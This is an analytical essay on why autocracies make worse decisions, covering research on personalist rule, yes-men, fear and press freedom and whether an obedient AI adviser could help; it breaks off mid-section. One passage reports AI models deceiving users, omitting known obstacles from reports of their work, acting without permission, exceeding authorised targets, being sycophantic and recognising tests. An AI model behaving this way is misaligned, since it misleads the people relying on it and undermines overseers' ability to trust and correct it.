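# Why autocracies make worse decisions, and which causes an AI adviser could remove

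## Four places where a ruler's decisions fail

In an autocracy, citizens cannot remove the ruler or ruling group through free elections. Some autocracies are personalist, meaning that one person or a very small circle decides without an effective check from a party, an army or a council. In others, called institutionalised, such a body can constrain the leader. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party did this by rotating the country's top leaders from 1930 to 1994. Nearly half of the world's people live under some form of non-democratic rule, according to *Authoritarian Institutions*, a survey of the economic research by Egorov and Sonin (2024).

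On average, autocracies have done worse than democracies on several measures, including economic growth, and personalist autocracies have done worst. Part of the shortfall comes from what the rulers want, since a ruler who took power to enrich his family will not govern for the country's inhabitants. The rest, the competence penalty, comes from bad decisions and bad execution. Better advice, for instance from a capable AI system, could shrink only the competence penalty, so it matters what causes it.

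The harm autocracy does to decision-making is easiest to see where a ruler's own decision led to his fall. Egorov and Sonin give three cases: General Leopoldo Galtieri's seizure of the Falkland Islands, Nicolae Ceaușescu's call for a mass meeting in December 1989, and Saddam Hussein's annexation of Kuwait. Each decision began a chain of events that ended the regime, and Egorov and Sonin attribute all three to the ruler's ignorance of crucial political facts. Because they chose cases that ended badly and left out rulers whose gambles succeeded, these cases can't show how large the harm is. But greed and cruelty alone can't explain the decisions, since greedy and cruel rulers also want to stay in power.

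### From report to result

A decision passes through four stages. Officials report facts to the ruler, the ruler interprets them and gives an order, and officials carry it out. Then the results come in, and someone may change course. Officials have to report the results too, so the fourth stage leads back to the first.

The mathematician Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, wrote this loop down as a pair of equations. His ruler sets a target path for some quantity, say tonnes of grain a year, and v stands for the gap between actual output and the target. Bad weather, strikes and price shocks keep knocking v away from zero, and the ruler answers each gap with a correction in proportion to its size. He cannot see the gap itself, though. He sees v − e, where e is the distortion that his advisers have built up in their reports. The gap therefore changes over time as

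dv = α(−v + e) dt + σ dW

where α is the strength of the ruler's response and σ dW stands for the random shocks. Suppose that output is 20 million tonnes short, so that v = −20, and that the advisers have hidden 15 million of the shortfall, so that e = −15. The ruler sees a gap of 5 million and orders a quarter of the correction he would have ordered had he known. If they hide all 20 million, he sees a plan fulfilled and does nothing.

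A second equation governs the distortion, e, which in most of the paper can only grow. Putkaradze argues that an adviser who returns to the truth makes the country appear to get worse overnight, and cannot explain the drop without admitting that he distorted his earlier reports. When the distortion is small enough that a slight correction would pass for ordinary fluctuation, Putkaradze lets it shrink, and the system becomes steadier. The model's pessimistic results therefore depend on an assumption about how advisers behave, and are not independent evidence that advisers behave that way.

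The model is still useful because it separates the ruler's goals, which are in the target path, from everything that goes wrong in pursuing them. Putkaradze studies the distortion e, but the equation can also represent other failures. A ruler who misjudges has the wrong α, so he responds too weakly or with a measure that widens the gap. Officials who cheat deliver only part of the correction he ordered. If nobody else can change the policy, α stays wrong until the ruler corrects it.

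### Four failures and one dam

When an outcome is bad by the ruler's own goals, a link is at fault if repairing it alone, with those goals and everything else unchanged, would improve the outcome. This gives four definitions of failure, one for each link.

- Information failure: the ruler lacks a true picture of the facts, whatever the reason. Would the outcome have been better if he had seen the truth?
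- Judgment failure: he has adequate facts and draws the wrong conclusion from them, by the standard of his own goals. Would it have been better if he had reasoned well?
- Incentive failure: advisers or officials gain by acting against what he intends. Would it have been better if they had served him faithfully?
- Correction failure: an error that others can see persists because nobody can reverse the policy or replace the ruler. Would it have been better if someone could have overruled him?

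A hypothetical ruler orders a dam to bring electricity to his capital. He sincerely wants the electricity and has no financial stake in the contracts. Ten years later the dam leaks so badly that the engineers keep the reservoir half empty, and the capital is dark most evenings. This failure could have come about in quite different ways.

In one of them, the cause was an information failure, and nobody lied. The survey team spaced its drill holes too widely and missed a band of fissured limestone under the left bank, so the geologists sincerely reported sound rock. Everyone after them did good work but relied on a wrong map. With an accurate one, they would have chosen a site two kilometres upstream.

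Or the drills do find the limestone, and the ruler gets a clear report. But he remembers that engineers also warned him about an earlier dam, which still stands, and he concludes that engineers exaggerate. Ten more reports would change nothing, because the failure is in how he interprets them.

The ruler may also read the report correctly and order the builders to pump cement into the fissures first. The minister of works gives the job to his brother-in-law, whose firm pumps half the cement and bills for all of it. The secret police tell the ruler within a month. He dismisses the firm, but the minister picks another that also cheats. The ruler keeps the minister because the minister's brother commands the garrison in the capital. The ruler knew the facts and gave the right order, but the minister's contractors did not carry it out.

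In the last case, water seeps from the bank during the first filling. The site engineers and the finance ministry both see it, but emptying the reservoir for repairs would delay the project by a year. The ruler refuses to do it because the dam bears his name, and no council, court or election can force him to. The correction failure is everything that happens after people see the leak, whatever kind of mistake caused it.

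A correction failure therefore prolongs a bad decision but never causes one. The power to overrule a ruler does not always help, since a parliament can also stop a sound dam project. This is why the definition requires that the outcome would have been better, not merely different. Autocrats sometimes change course voluntarily. Egorov and Sonin cite Miller (2015), who found that autocracies spend more on education and welfare after a bad election result. But such elections do not let voters correct the ruler against his will. He uses them to gather information, discipline bureaucrats or project strength, and voters cannot replace him.

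The test can miss failures when two links fail at once. If the limestone was there and the contractor would have cheated on any site, repairing either link alone still leaves a leaking dam, and a careless reader would conclude that neither link had failed. One has to test the repairs together as well as separately.

### Why lies do not make information and incentives the same thing

Most false reports to dictators have a motive behind them. The advisers Putkaradze describes distort what they report because they fear the ruler, and other rulers hear little because they chose subordinates for loyalty over ability. Information failure can therefore look like just a form of incentive failure.

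A geologist who hides the limestone to please the ruler fails both tests, because the dam would have stood if he had been faithful or if the ruler had learned the truth from somebody else. But either failure can occur without the other. Honest people can misinform a ruler, as the survey team did, and a ruler who knows everything can still have a thief for a minister. The remedies also differ, since a second source of facts corrects the effect of a lie without reforming the liar or getting cement pumped into the rock.

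Sources of facts also have drawbacks for the ruler, which Egorov and Sonin describe as a dilemma. A free press informs the ruler but also the citizens, who may learn that he is corrupt, or how many of their neighbours would join a revolt. Secret services and digital surveillance keep the facts private, but a ruler who relies on the secret services in effect shares power and rents with them. There is some evidence that rulers weigh these drawbacks. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009) found that more oil is associated with less press freedom in dictatorships but not in democracies. They interpret this to mean that a ruler with oil money can manage while poorly informed, whereas a poor one needs the press to keep his bureaucrats at work.

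A ruler who gives up knowledge for safety may be making a sensible trade by his own standard, so his ignorance does not show that he is a fool. It still counts as an information failure because, under the test, the truth reaches him and nothing else changes, and he would gladly have it on those terms.

### What the ruler wants

Suppose instead that the ruler ordered the dam because the contractor pays him a third of the price, or because the reservoir will flood the valley of a people who once rebelled against him. The dam leaks and the capital has no electricity, but he is content. Repairing the chain would not help the capital, and better information would only help him flood the valley sooner. Likewise, a war that a ruler wants whatever the consequences may ruin the country without being an error by his own standard, though a war he started because he expected to win it in a week may well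 be one.

Much of what looks like economic folly is a deliberate choice by rulers or elites, with bad results for everyone else. Egorov and Sonin argue that authoritarian institutions exist mainly to keep a narrow elite in power so that it can collect rents. In Sonin's 2003 model, the richest people prefer weak courts because they can pay for private protection and profit from other people's lack of it. A ruler may refuse to share power even when he sees that sharing some would leave him better off, because he fears that the people he lets in will later push him out.

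One argument suggests that goals should matter less than this. The economist Mancur Olson compared a settled dictator to a stationary bandit, who robs the same people year after year and so has a reason to let them prosper. If he was right, long-serving rulers want roughly what the country needs, and their failures come mostly from incompetence. Egorov and Sonin reply that the historical record contradicts him. Hitler, Stalin and Mao had the most power and, by Olson's reasoning, the largest stake in their countries, yet they led those countries into disaster. In general, the longer a dictator has stayed in power, the poorer the results.

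Egorov and Sonin attribute part of this to incompetence, because rulers prefer loyal subordinates to able ones. It is equally possible that these rulers never cared much about prosperity, and the growth figures fit both explanations. Egorov and Sonin describe the Chinese and Soviet famines as gross mismanagement coupled with disregard for human life, which combines the two causes. Better evidence for separating them is an outcome in which the ruler lost something he demonstrably valued, such as his army or his office, or an archive that records what he meant to happen.

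### The obedient AI adviser

An obedient AI adviser is an AI system that answers the ruler's questions well, follows his instructions and has no ambitions of its own. The idea is useful even if no such system exists, because we can still ask which of the four failures would remain if the ruler had one. Such an adviser would appeal to an autocrat because it has no designs on his position, unlike an able minister, who might one day want the ruler's job.

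*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for national AI policy, takes a hopeful view. It recommends giving leaders at all levels forecasts from AI systems that developers have tuned for accuracy, even where the forecasts contradict popular opinion. In an autocracy, however, the opinion that most needs contradicting is the ruler's. An obedient system will stop contradicting him if he tells it to, and it may do so without being told, because AI systems tend to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy). Obedience and candour can therefore conflict, and the definition assumes a ruler who wants candour.

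It also leaves out the people who build and run the machine, hold its passwords and supply its data. They have careers, relatives and fears like everyone else at court. A minister who could falsify a geological survey can also falsify the file that the machine reads. A ruler who cannot check the software depends on his engineers much as he did on his geologists.

Current systems also do not fully meet the definition. On 28 September 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relayed that OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, who heads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short in tests of whether a system follows human intent. It showed more deception than its predecessor, sometimes failing to disclose accurately what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

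On 17 November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to a summary from OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model and a lighter sister model did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI is still looking into the causes (Infobae, *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*, 2026).

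There is evidence on the other side. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test that the company built after its agents broke into another company's systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. These are mostly tests of software agents at work, and none involved advising a head of state. Still, staying within orders and reporting frankly seem to be separate skills, and a ruler needs both. An adviser that leaves out obstacles gives him the same problem he had with his officials. He could test it first, but GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, so good behaviour in a trial is weaker assurance than it looks.

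*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), a theoretical essay, argues that a ruler could do little about a disobedient AI adviser because AI agents lack the psychology that makes punishment work on people. It predicts that authoritarian states will find that systems they tried to align develop in ways they can neither foresee nor punish. The essay doesn't test this prediction, and an adviser that really had no ambitions would not need punishing. But autocrats usually rely on fear to control disloyalty, and they could not do so with an AI adviser.

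Finally, an adviser can be obedient and accurate and still make its user's decisions worse. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models someone deciding whether to treat a patient whose condition has three possible states. Without AI, she pays for diagnostic tests before she acts. The AI identifies the severe state perfectly but does not tell the other two apart, and once she has its answer she orders no tests. Her decisions are then worth about 17.6% less than without the AI, not counting the money she saves on tests. She comes out ahead when the savings are counted, but in another example, which uses a different formula for the cost of information, she is worse off whether or not they are counted. With only two possible states, accurate advice cannot do this kind of harm.

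In the dam example, the bank could be sound, leaking or about to collapse. The machine correctly rules out an imminent collapse, so the ruler cancels the drilling that would have found the leak. This saves him the cost of drilling but leaves the capital with a leaking dam.

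## How large the penalty is and which autocracies pay it

It is hard to measure how much autocracy lowers a country's income, because countries seldom change regime in calm years. The economist Daron Acemoglu told MIT News that dictatorships collapse when the economy is in trouble, so a new democracy starts out in a deep recession and takes several years to recover. Comparing income just before and just after the change can therefore make democracy look like the cause of a slump that began before it.

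Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, dealt with this by predicting each country's income from its own recent past. In simplified notation, their equation is

income(t) = β · democracy(t) + γ₁ · income(t−1) + … + γ₄ · income(t−4) + country effect + year effect + error

Income is the logarithm of GDP per head, and democracy is 1 if a country is a democracy and 0 if it isn't. Including income from the four previous years controls for the slump. The country effect controls for permanent features such as geography, and the year effect controls for shocks that hit every country at once. β is the gap between a country's income in the first year after it becomes a democracy and the path its income was already on.

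A small β can grow into a large difference, because most of a gain in income lasts into the next year. If 96% of it does, a country that gains 0.8% in its first year as a democracy keeps nearly all of that and adds another 0.8% in the second year, and the total gradually approaches 0.8/(1 − 0.96), or 20%. Acemoglu and colleagues found that democratisation raises GDP per head by about 20% in the long run. By Acemoglu's account, new democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years, are a little richer after 10 to 15, and reach the 20% after 25.

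Two other methods gave similar results. One reweights the sample so that countries that democratised resemble those that did not. The other uses regional waves of democratisation, assuming that a wave in neighbouring countries pushes a country towards democracy for reasons unrelated to its own economy. The gains from democratising appear to come from greater investment in capital, schooling and health. By this estimate, a country that stays autocratic loses about a sixth of the income it would have had as a democracy.

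### Splitting the autocracies

That equation uses a single number for all autocracies, so it treats Mexico under its ruling party and Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko as the same kind of regime. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu 2025, a working paper revised in January 2026) keeps the method and adds a second indicator, which equals 1 only in personalist autocracies. The first indicator now compares institutionalised autocracies with democracies, and the second gives the extra loss, if any, under personalist rule. The data cover up to 179 countries from 1960 to 2010.

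In the raw averages, democracies grew by 2.4% a year between 1961 and 2010, institutionalised autocracies by 2.31% and personalist autocracies by 1.37%. A gap of one percentage point compounds to a 64% difference in income over fifty years, though it is small next to the year-to-year swings in a single country's growth.

Before splitting the autocracies into groups, Blattman and colleagues checked for an overall income penalty, using eight common datasets that classify countries as autocracies. In five of them, a country that became autocratic lost between 0.5% and 0.8% of its income in the first year. In the other three, the effect was close to zero. Part of the disagreement comes from which countries the datasets cover. Two of the three without a penalty leave out very small countries and have gaps for some larger ones, and the penalty in the other datasets shrinks when they are limited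 to the same countries.

Another part comes from hybrid regimes, which hold elections with real opposition parties but fall short of democracy. Blattman and colleagues usually count them as autocracies. Three of their datasets allow hybrids to be counted as democracies instead. Only one of the three had shown a penalty, and the recount cut it by half and left it statistically insignificant. In *The Political U*, Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026) applied the method of Acemoglu and colleagues to about 170 countries over 1960–2024, treating hybrids as a separate category, and attribute to them about 20% lower GDP per head. So some of the penalty that earlier studies attributed to autocracy may come from hybrid regimes.

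It is therefore important to check that personalism is not just another name for hybrid or harsh rule. The Soviet Union after Stalin was a hard autocracy with a strong party, while Venezuela under Hugo Chávez held contested elections but concentrated power in one man. When Blattman and colleagues included both harshness and personalism in the same model, the personalist penalty remained for the measures that had shown one.

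### Six measures of one-man rule

There is no agreed way to tell who really decides in a dictatorship, so Blattman and colleagues used six measures, each turned into a yes-or-no answer. The table gives the estimated percentage difference in income in the first year after a change of regime. An asterisk marks estimates significant at the 1% level.

| Measure | What it records | Personalist against institutionalised | Personalist against democratic |
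|---|---|---|---|
| Power consolidation | Offices the ruler holds, relatives in office, freedom from party and army | −0.99* | −0.96* |
| Veto players | Whether any other branch of government can block a change of policy | −0.86* | −0.90* |
| Regime category | Historians' and political scientists' classification of the regime as personalist, wholly or in part | −0.64 | −0.24 |
| Latent personalism | The ruler's hold over the security forces, ruling party and army | +0.12 | +0.12 |
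| Executive constraints | Institutional limits on the chief executive | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Presidentialism | Experts' ratings of courts, legislature and other legal checks | +0.23 | +0.03 |

Only two of the six measures show a significant penalty, and in both cases it is close to 1% in the first year. A second coding of autocracy raises the estimate for power consolidation to 1.1%. If income were as persistent as in the example above, a first-year loss of 1% would approach 25% in the long run. The regime category also shows a significant penalty in most of the seven alternative GDP series that Blattman and colleagues tried, though usually at a weaker level of significance. The estimate for presidentialism has the opposite sign, and in three of those series personalist regimes, by that measure, do significantly better than institutionalised ones.

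Blattman and colleagues conclude that whenever an autocratic penalty appears, it falls on personalist regimes. Institutionalised autocracies never differ significantly from democracies in their table, but this doesn't show that the two perform equally well. With power consolidation as the measure, the estimated gap between them is 0.03%, with a margin of error of about 0.7% in either direction, so the penalty could be as large as the one the same coding gave for autocracies as a whole. The estimate also rests on few cases, because democracies in those data turned directly into institutionalised autocracies only six times, compared with 34 times into personalist ones.

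The six measures also agree only weakly with each other. Among autocracies, most of the correlations between them are around 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They all classify Augusto Pinochet's Chile as personalist, though they differ on the dates, but they disagree about Mao's China and about Iran under both the Shah and the ayatollahs. The veto-player measure is also blunt, since it classifies three-quarters of all years under autocracy as personalist. Its penalty is no longer statistically significant when one uses the full scale instead of a yes-or-no classification. The result for power consolidation holds up better.

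For these two measures, the penalty holds up in most other tests. Blattman and colleagues dropped years of extreme growth, dropped one country at a time, left out the planned economies and allowed for changes of leader. They also added the leader's years in office and found that longer tenure went with slightly higher income, though almost never significantly. Egorov and Sonin observe that results worsen the longer a dictator stays, but these regressions are a weak test of that claim because they pool dictators with elected leaders.

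Treating this correlation as causal assumes that nothing besides the regime and past income affects income in the following years. Suppose a finance minister sees that the country's main mine is nearly exhausted, two years before output falls. The president uses the coming emergency to shut the party congress and rule by decree. When GDP then drops, the regression attributes the drop to personalist rule because GDP showed no decline in the four earlier years. Blattman and colleagues urge caution about causal claims from such data, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

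### Miracles, disasters and averages

Averages hide large differences among autocracies. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, assembled growth data for more than 180 polities, in some cases back to 1789, and found that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies. This holds over short and long periods, both between countries and within the same country over time. He cites an earlier study of 1950–1990 in which autocracies dominated the lists of both growth miracles and growth disasters.

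Knutsen also found that single-party autocracies grew faster than personalist regimes and monarchies, as did autocracies with better organised parties. This fits the table above. But autocracies with stronger legislatures did not grow faster, nor did those whose rulers depend on a larger group of supporters. Together with the weak results for presidentialism and executive constraints, this suggests that formal legal checks matter less than whether a party or an army can restrain the ruler in practice. Latent personalism fits this reading poorly, because it concerns the party and the army but shows no penalty.

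The political scientist Timoneda (2024) objects that many highly personalist regimes perform well. That is compatible with an average growth gap of one percentage point, because growth under personalist rulers varies so widely that many of them must outperform the typical democracy. The objection does count against any theory in which concentrated power alone is enough to ruin an economy. It doesn't settle whether the successful rulers deserve credit for the growth.

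In *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (2020), Rizio and Skali estimated whether growth under each of 661 autocrats, in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010, differed significantly from the average. Even if leaders had no effect, luck would make growth look significantly high under about 2.5% of them and significantly low under another 2.5%. Growth was significantly high under 3.3% (about 22 autocrats), which is within the range of chance, and significantly low under 6.8% (about 45), which is more than chance would explain.

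The method can overstate rulers' achievements because it attributes everything that happens during their rule to them. So Rizio and Skali also compared growth just before and just after each of the notable autocrats took office. Growth fell under the bad ones, while under the apparently good ones, growth in the first five or ten years was no different from before. They conclude that the few successful autocrats mostly benefited from growth that was already under way.

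The test assumes that growth is equally noisy everywhere, but Knutsen finds that it is noisier in autocracies. The extra noise should make too many autocrats appear to raise growth and too many appear to lower it. That makes the shortage of autocrats who appear to raise growth more convincing and the surplus who appear to lower it less so, although the fall in growth after the second group took power is separate evidence against them. Rizio and Skali also count the leaders of hybrid regimes as autocrats. Among full autocracies alone, the share of growth-positive rulers rises to 4.7%, which is weak evidence that a few more of them did raise growth. Nine in ten autocrats were indistinguishable from the average, which may mean that they did no harm or that a reign of a few years is too short to show it.

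Their results still make it harder to use the East Asian success stories as a general argument for strong rulers. Blattman and colleagues point out that the fast-growing autocracies people usually cite, such as Singapore and China during its decades of rapid growth, had some institution around the leader.

### When the government writes the figures

These findings all depend on GDP statistics, which autocracies produce in offices that answer to the autocrat. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martinez checked reported GDP against satellite records of light at night. Lights generally get brighter as an economy grows, and a government can't make them brighter by changing its statistics. If the same increase in light goes with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies, the autocracies are most likely exaggerating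 their growth.

Knutsen argues that if autocracies exaggerate their economic figures, growth studies that take those figures at face value will understate the advantage of democracy. But a government that always adds 10% to its GDP doesn't bias estimates like those above, because the country effect absorbs a constant error. The estimates are biased when the exaggeration begins with the change of regime. If a country becomes autocratic, loses 1% of its income and starts adding 1% to the income it reports, the data will show no penalty.

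Exaggerated GDP figures seem less of a danger when comparing kinds of autocracy. Blattman and colleagues ran a version of Martinez's test that let the relation between light and GDP differ for personalist regimes. Overall, 10% more light went with a little under 2% more reported GDP. That relation did not differ significantly with any of the six measures of personalism, and most of the estimates suggested less exaggeration under personalist rule. The test covers roughly half as many country-years as the main analysis and its margins of error are wide, so it would miss a modest difference.

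Even when figures are certainly exaggerated, they do not show whether the ruler is misled too. He may have ordered the false number for foreign lenders while knowing the true one. Or provincial officials may have invented it to please him, in which case he is as misinformed as the lenders.

### Three channels and four failures

Blattman and colleagues name three likely ways a personalist ruler makes his country poorer: low private investment, poor public goods and conflict. They describe the evidence as suggestive. It is also uneven, because the two measures produce similar estimates of the penalty's size but different results for its source.

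With power consolidation, private investment in the first year is about 4.5% lower than in institutionalised autocracies, while public investment is the same. Riots are nine percentage points more likely in a given year, against an average of 25%. Schooling and child mortality hardly differ. With veto players, private investment is no lower, but secondary school enrolment is 2.7% lower, child mortality is slightly higher, the state collects less tax, and civil war is almost three percentage points more likely, against an average of 4%.

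Low private investment is sometimes a sign of bad policy. Bizzarro, in a conference paper on personalism and the economy, argues that personalist leaders flip between short-sighted policies, which wastes resources and makes it hard for firms to plan. That would be a failure of judgment. Blattman and colleagues favour an explanation in which nobody makes a mistake. In their account, investors don't build factories because nothing stops the ruler from taking them afterwards. Even a well-informed, clever ruler who sincerely wants a factory built cannot credibly promise to leave it alone. A ruling party or legislature with real power would give investors some protection.

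This loss doesn't fit any of the four failures. As with a correction failure, giving others the power to overrule him would fix it, but there is no error to correct. An AI adviser could explain the problem to him perfectly without solving it.

The cause of poor public goods is just as ambiguous. A ruler who depends on a few hundred people may find it cheaper to pay them off than to build schools for millions, in which case the empty classrooms result from his own priorities. If he wants schools but district officers pocket the money, the cause is an incentive failure. Or he may not know the classrooms are empty because nobody has told him. Enrolment falls in all three cases, so enrolment statistics alone can't distinguish them.

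Conflict can come from ignorance too, as when a ruler invades a neighbour because he does not know how hard its army will fight. It can also come from his goals, since a leader whom nobody can hold to account bears little of the harm of war and keeps much of the gain. Or his allies, like the factory owner, may not trust him, and may desert him because they doubt he will reward them afterwards.

Two further results bear more directly on competence, but neither clearly shows that personalist rulers make worse decisions. Waste and botched projects should lower total factor productivity, the output that a country's capital and labour don't explain. Under the power-consolidation measure, productivity was about 1.3% lower in personalist than in institutionalised autocracies, which is consistent with incompetence, but it was roughly level with productivity in democracies, which is not. Bizzarro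 also expects personalist leaders to manage the economy worse and reform it less, yet Blattman and colleagues found no consistent difference in inflation crises, trade or market reforms.

*Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) constructs a statistical proxy for how much governments care about the long run, using data from more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019. Democracies score higher on average. But the proxy doesn't cleanly separate goals from competence, because the paper infers priorities from observed outcomes. A ruler who wants good schools but builds them badly will tend to score like one who never wanted them.

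The measured penalty is a net figure, so the harm from bad decisions could be larger. Rizio and Skali review arguments that autocrats have advantages, such as being able to hold down consumption to pay for investment or ignore lobbies that a democratic government would have to please. If such advantages exist, an institutionalised autocracy might gain 1% from them, lose 1% to bad decisions and show no penalty. Its rulers would have as much to gain from better advice as those of a country with a visible penalty.

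Even with better growth data, we could not assign each of the four failures a fixed share of the penalty, because their effects multiply instead of adding up. Suppose a government's projects succeed only if its facts are right and its officials are honest, and each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. A quarter of the projects then succeed. Correcting the information first raises success from 25% to 50%, which is all a ruler gains by hiring an excellent adviser while keeping corrupt officials. If the ruler reforms the officials first, correcting the information raises success from 50% to 100%. Either order is valid, so the share due to information depends on which failure is fixed first.

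## Information failure: what the ruler is not told

A ruler can build on the wrong site because an honest survey team missed a band of limestone. More often, somebody in the country knows the truth, but it doesn't reach the ruler. This happens for several separate reasons, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### Yes-men

Subordinates may have a reason to distort their reports even when their superior is patient and punishes nobody. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traced this to the way firms judge work that they cannot measure. A supervisor who can't check a report against the facts can only compare it with her own opinion. She has to reward good reports, or the worker won't make the effort to gather information. So she ends up rewarding reports that agree with her, and the worker tries to guess what she thinks.

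A simplified version shows how much this costs. A ruler has his own rough idea of the harvest, which we can call m. An inspector tours the farms and arrives at an estimate, w. From speeches and gossip he also forms a guess, h, of what the ruler believes. The ruler pays him more the closer his report comes to m, so his best report is a weighted average:

report = (1 − λ) · w + λ · h

The weight λ equals A/(A + H), where A is the variance of the difference between the ruler's estimate of the harvest and the inspector's, and H is the variance of the error in the inspector's guess at the ruler's estimate. If the inspector has no idea what the ruler thinks, λ is 0 and he reports honestly, because his own finding is also his best clue to the ruler's opinion. λ rises to 1 when he knows the ruler's opinion exactly, and the ruler then learns nothing because the inspector repeats that opinion.

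A fully rational ruler would discount the report. Suppose λ is one half, so the inspector reports the midpoint between his finding and his guess of the ruler's opinion. If the ruler believes that the harvest is 100 million tonnes and the inspector reports 90, the ruler infers a true finding of 80. But this assumes that the inspector guessed his opinion correctly. If the inspector thought the ruler believed it was 90, he found 90, and if he thought the ruler believed it was 110, he found 70. The ruler sees only the report, so he can't tell these cases apart. Discounting therefore removes the bias on average but leaves an error, which grows as inspectors get better at reading the ruler. With λ at 0.9, an error of one million tonnes in the inspector's guess causes an error of nine million in the ruler's inference.

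An autocrat who says in a televised speech what he expects lets every inspector in the country know exactly which findings would match his opinion. If he then takes their reports at face value, he counts each repetition of that opinion as independent confirmation.

Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay. A worker on a flat salary has no reason to conform to his manager's views, but he also has no reason to gather information, so the firm has to choose between effort and honesty. Conformity also tends to centralise decisions, which in a government would leave more of them to a ruler who hears less of the truth.

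Prendergast's model is about firms. In *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Block (2001) replied that the real problem lies in government, because a firm full of yes-men loses money and tends to go bankrupt, while a government has no such automatic signal. Block probably overstates how quickly flattery hurts a firm in the market, but the contrast is fair for an autocracy, where the equivalent of bankruptcy is a coup or a lost war.

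### Fear

In Putkaradze's model, advisers distort their reports because they fear the ruler. The ruler controls events well for a few months to a year, and then the country deteriorates over many years while the distortion grows. Throughout, he believes his government is doing a reasonable if imperfect job. Advisers distort more when the country is in difficulty, so their reports are inaccurate just when he needs them.

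Putkaradze matched the model to Soviet grain production between 1928 and 1940. Twelve years of data from one country can't establish that false reports shaped the production curve, because collectivisation alone could have done so.

A ruler who understands the problem can look for sources outside his inner circle, though its members have strong reasons to obstruct him. He can also promise not to punish people who bring bad news, but nothing makes him keep the promise. The factory owner faced the same problem with a ruler who swore not to seize his factory. If one adviser loses his post after a frank report, others will stop trusting the promise, even after years of reassurance.

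### Citizens who hide what they think

The public is afraid too. The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued in 1998 that the more people fear a ruler, the less they criticize him, so he knows less about what they think and has more reason to feel insecure. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) formally modeled this argument in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* and found it only partly right, because a repressive state also makes it easier to call out the troops.

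In the model, the ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both watch a public sign, such as the mood of a crowd. If he is popular, the crowd always cheers. If he isn't, it still cheers with probability q, which rises with repression. Let p be the chance, before the crowd gathers, that he is popular. After hearing cheers, both sides should put that chance at

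p / (p + (1 − p) · q)

Suppose p is 40%. In a mild regime, where q might be 10%, cheering raises the chance that the ruler is popular to 87%. The opposition believes the cheers and stays at home, so the ruler needs no troops. In a very harsh regime, where q is 90%, cheering raises the chance only to 43%, so it gives almost no information about his popularity. But the ruler already pays his security forces and mobilises them whatever the crowd does, so he stays in power, though he wastes some money.

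The ruler is in danger at intermediate values of q. If q is 50%, cheering raises the chance that he is popular to 57%. Mobilising is still expensive, so he may gamble that the cheers are genuine and not mobilise, while the opposition may think a 43% chance that they are false is enough to act on. If both take the gamble and he is unpopular, he falls.

Gehlbach and colleagues count Nicolae Ceaușescu among the rulers who lost this gamble. A crowd in Bucharest's Palace Square cheered him in 1968 when he denounced the invasion of Czechoslovakia. When he spoke there in December 1989, the crowd jeered, and he was executed four days later.

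Wintrobe's conclusion therefore holds for only some autocrats. The model doesn't imply that the ruler in the middle should ease repression, since a milder regime hears more open discontent and is worse prepared for it. He may do better to hold partly competitive elections, because winning is some evidence of popularity even when everyone knows that fraud contributed.

All this assumes that the ruler and the opposition know equally little about what people think. If a technology showed the ruler alone what they really thought, he could call out the troops only when public support was faked, and save the expense otherwise.

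### The press and the price of bread

A ruler can learn the truth from outside the chain of command. If a newspaper prints a photograph of an unfinished road, he knows that the governor who reported it complete was lying. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin use this to explain the finding about oil and press freedom discussed earlier. A dictator can't see how hard his bureaucrats work, so he can't reward the good ones. A free press lets him see this, and governors who expect to read about their roads in the paper finish them. A dictator with oil wells depends less on roads and taxes, so he has less reason to allow a press that also informs his citizens.

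This explains why some dictators tolerate freer media than others, and the oil pattern fits this explanation. But the same pattern would appear if oil money simply let rulers buy up the newspapers. A ruler who closes the press also still needs credible information to manage threats from the elite, as Talgatova (2026) points out in *Information Control in Autocracies*, a review of the research.

The ruler can also learn from market prices. If a flood cuts off a region's grain, bread there gets more expensive, and anyone who looks at the price can tell that something is wrong. If the government fixes the price of bread, it stays the same even as the shelves empty, and the ruler has to rely on reports again.

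In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a planner could never replace prices, because much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local, out of date within hours or impossible to put into words. The Khaleej Times column *Would AI-enabled communism work?* quotes his remark that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics" and concludes that even an all-powerful language model couldn't handle it.

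### What automatic monitors revealed

China has run something close to an experiment on whether technology can recover information that rulers are not getting. During its "war on pollution", the government suspected local tampering with air quality readings and automated the monitors. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied how reported PM10, the concentration of airborne particles less than 10 micrometres across, changed.

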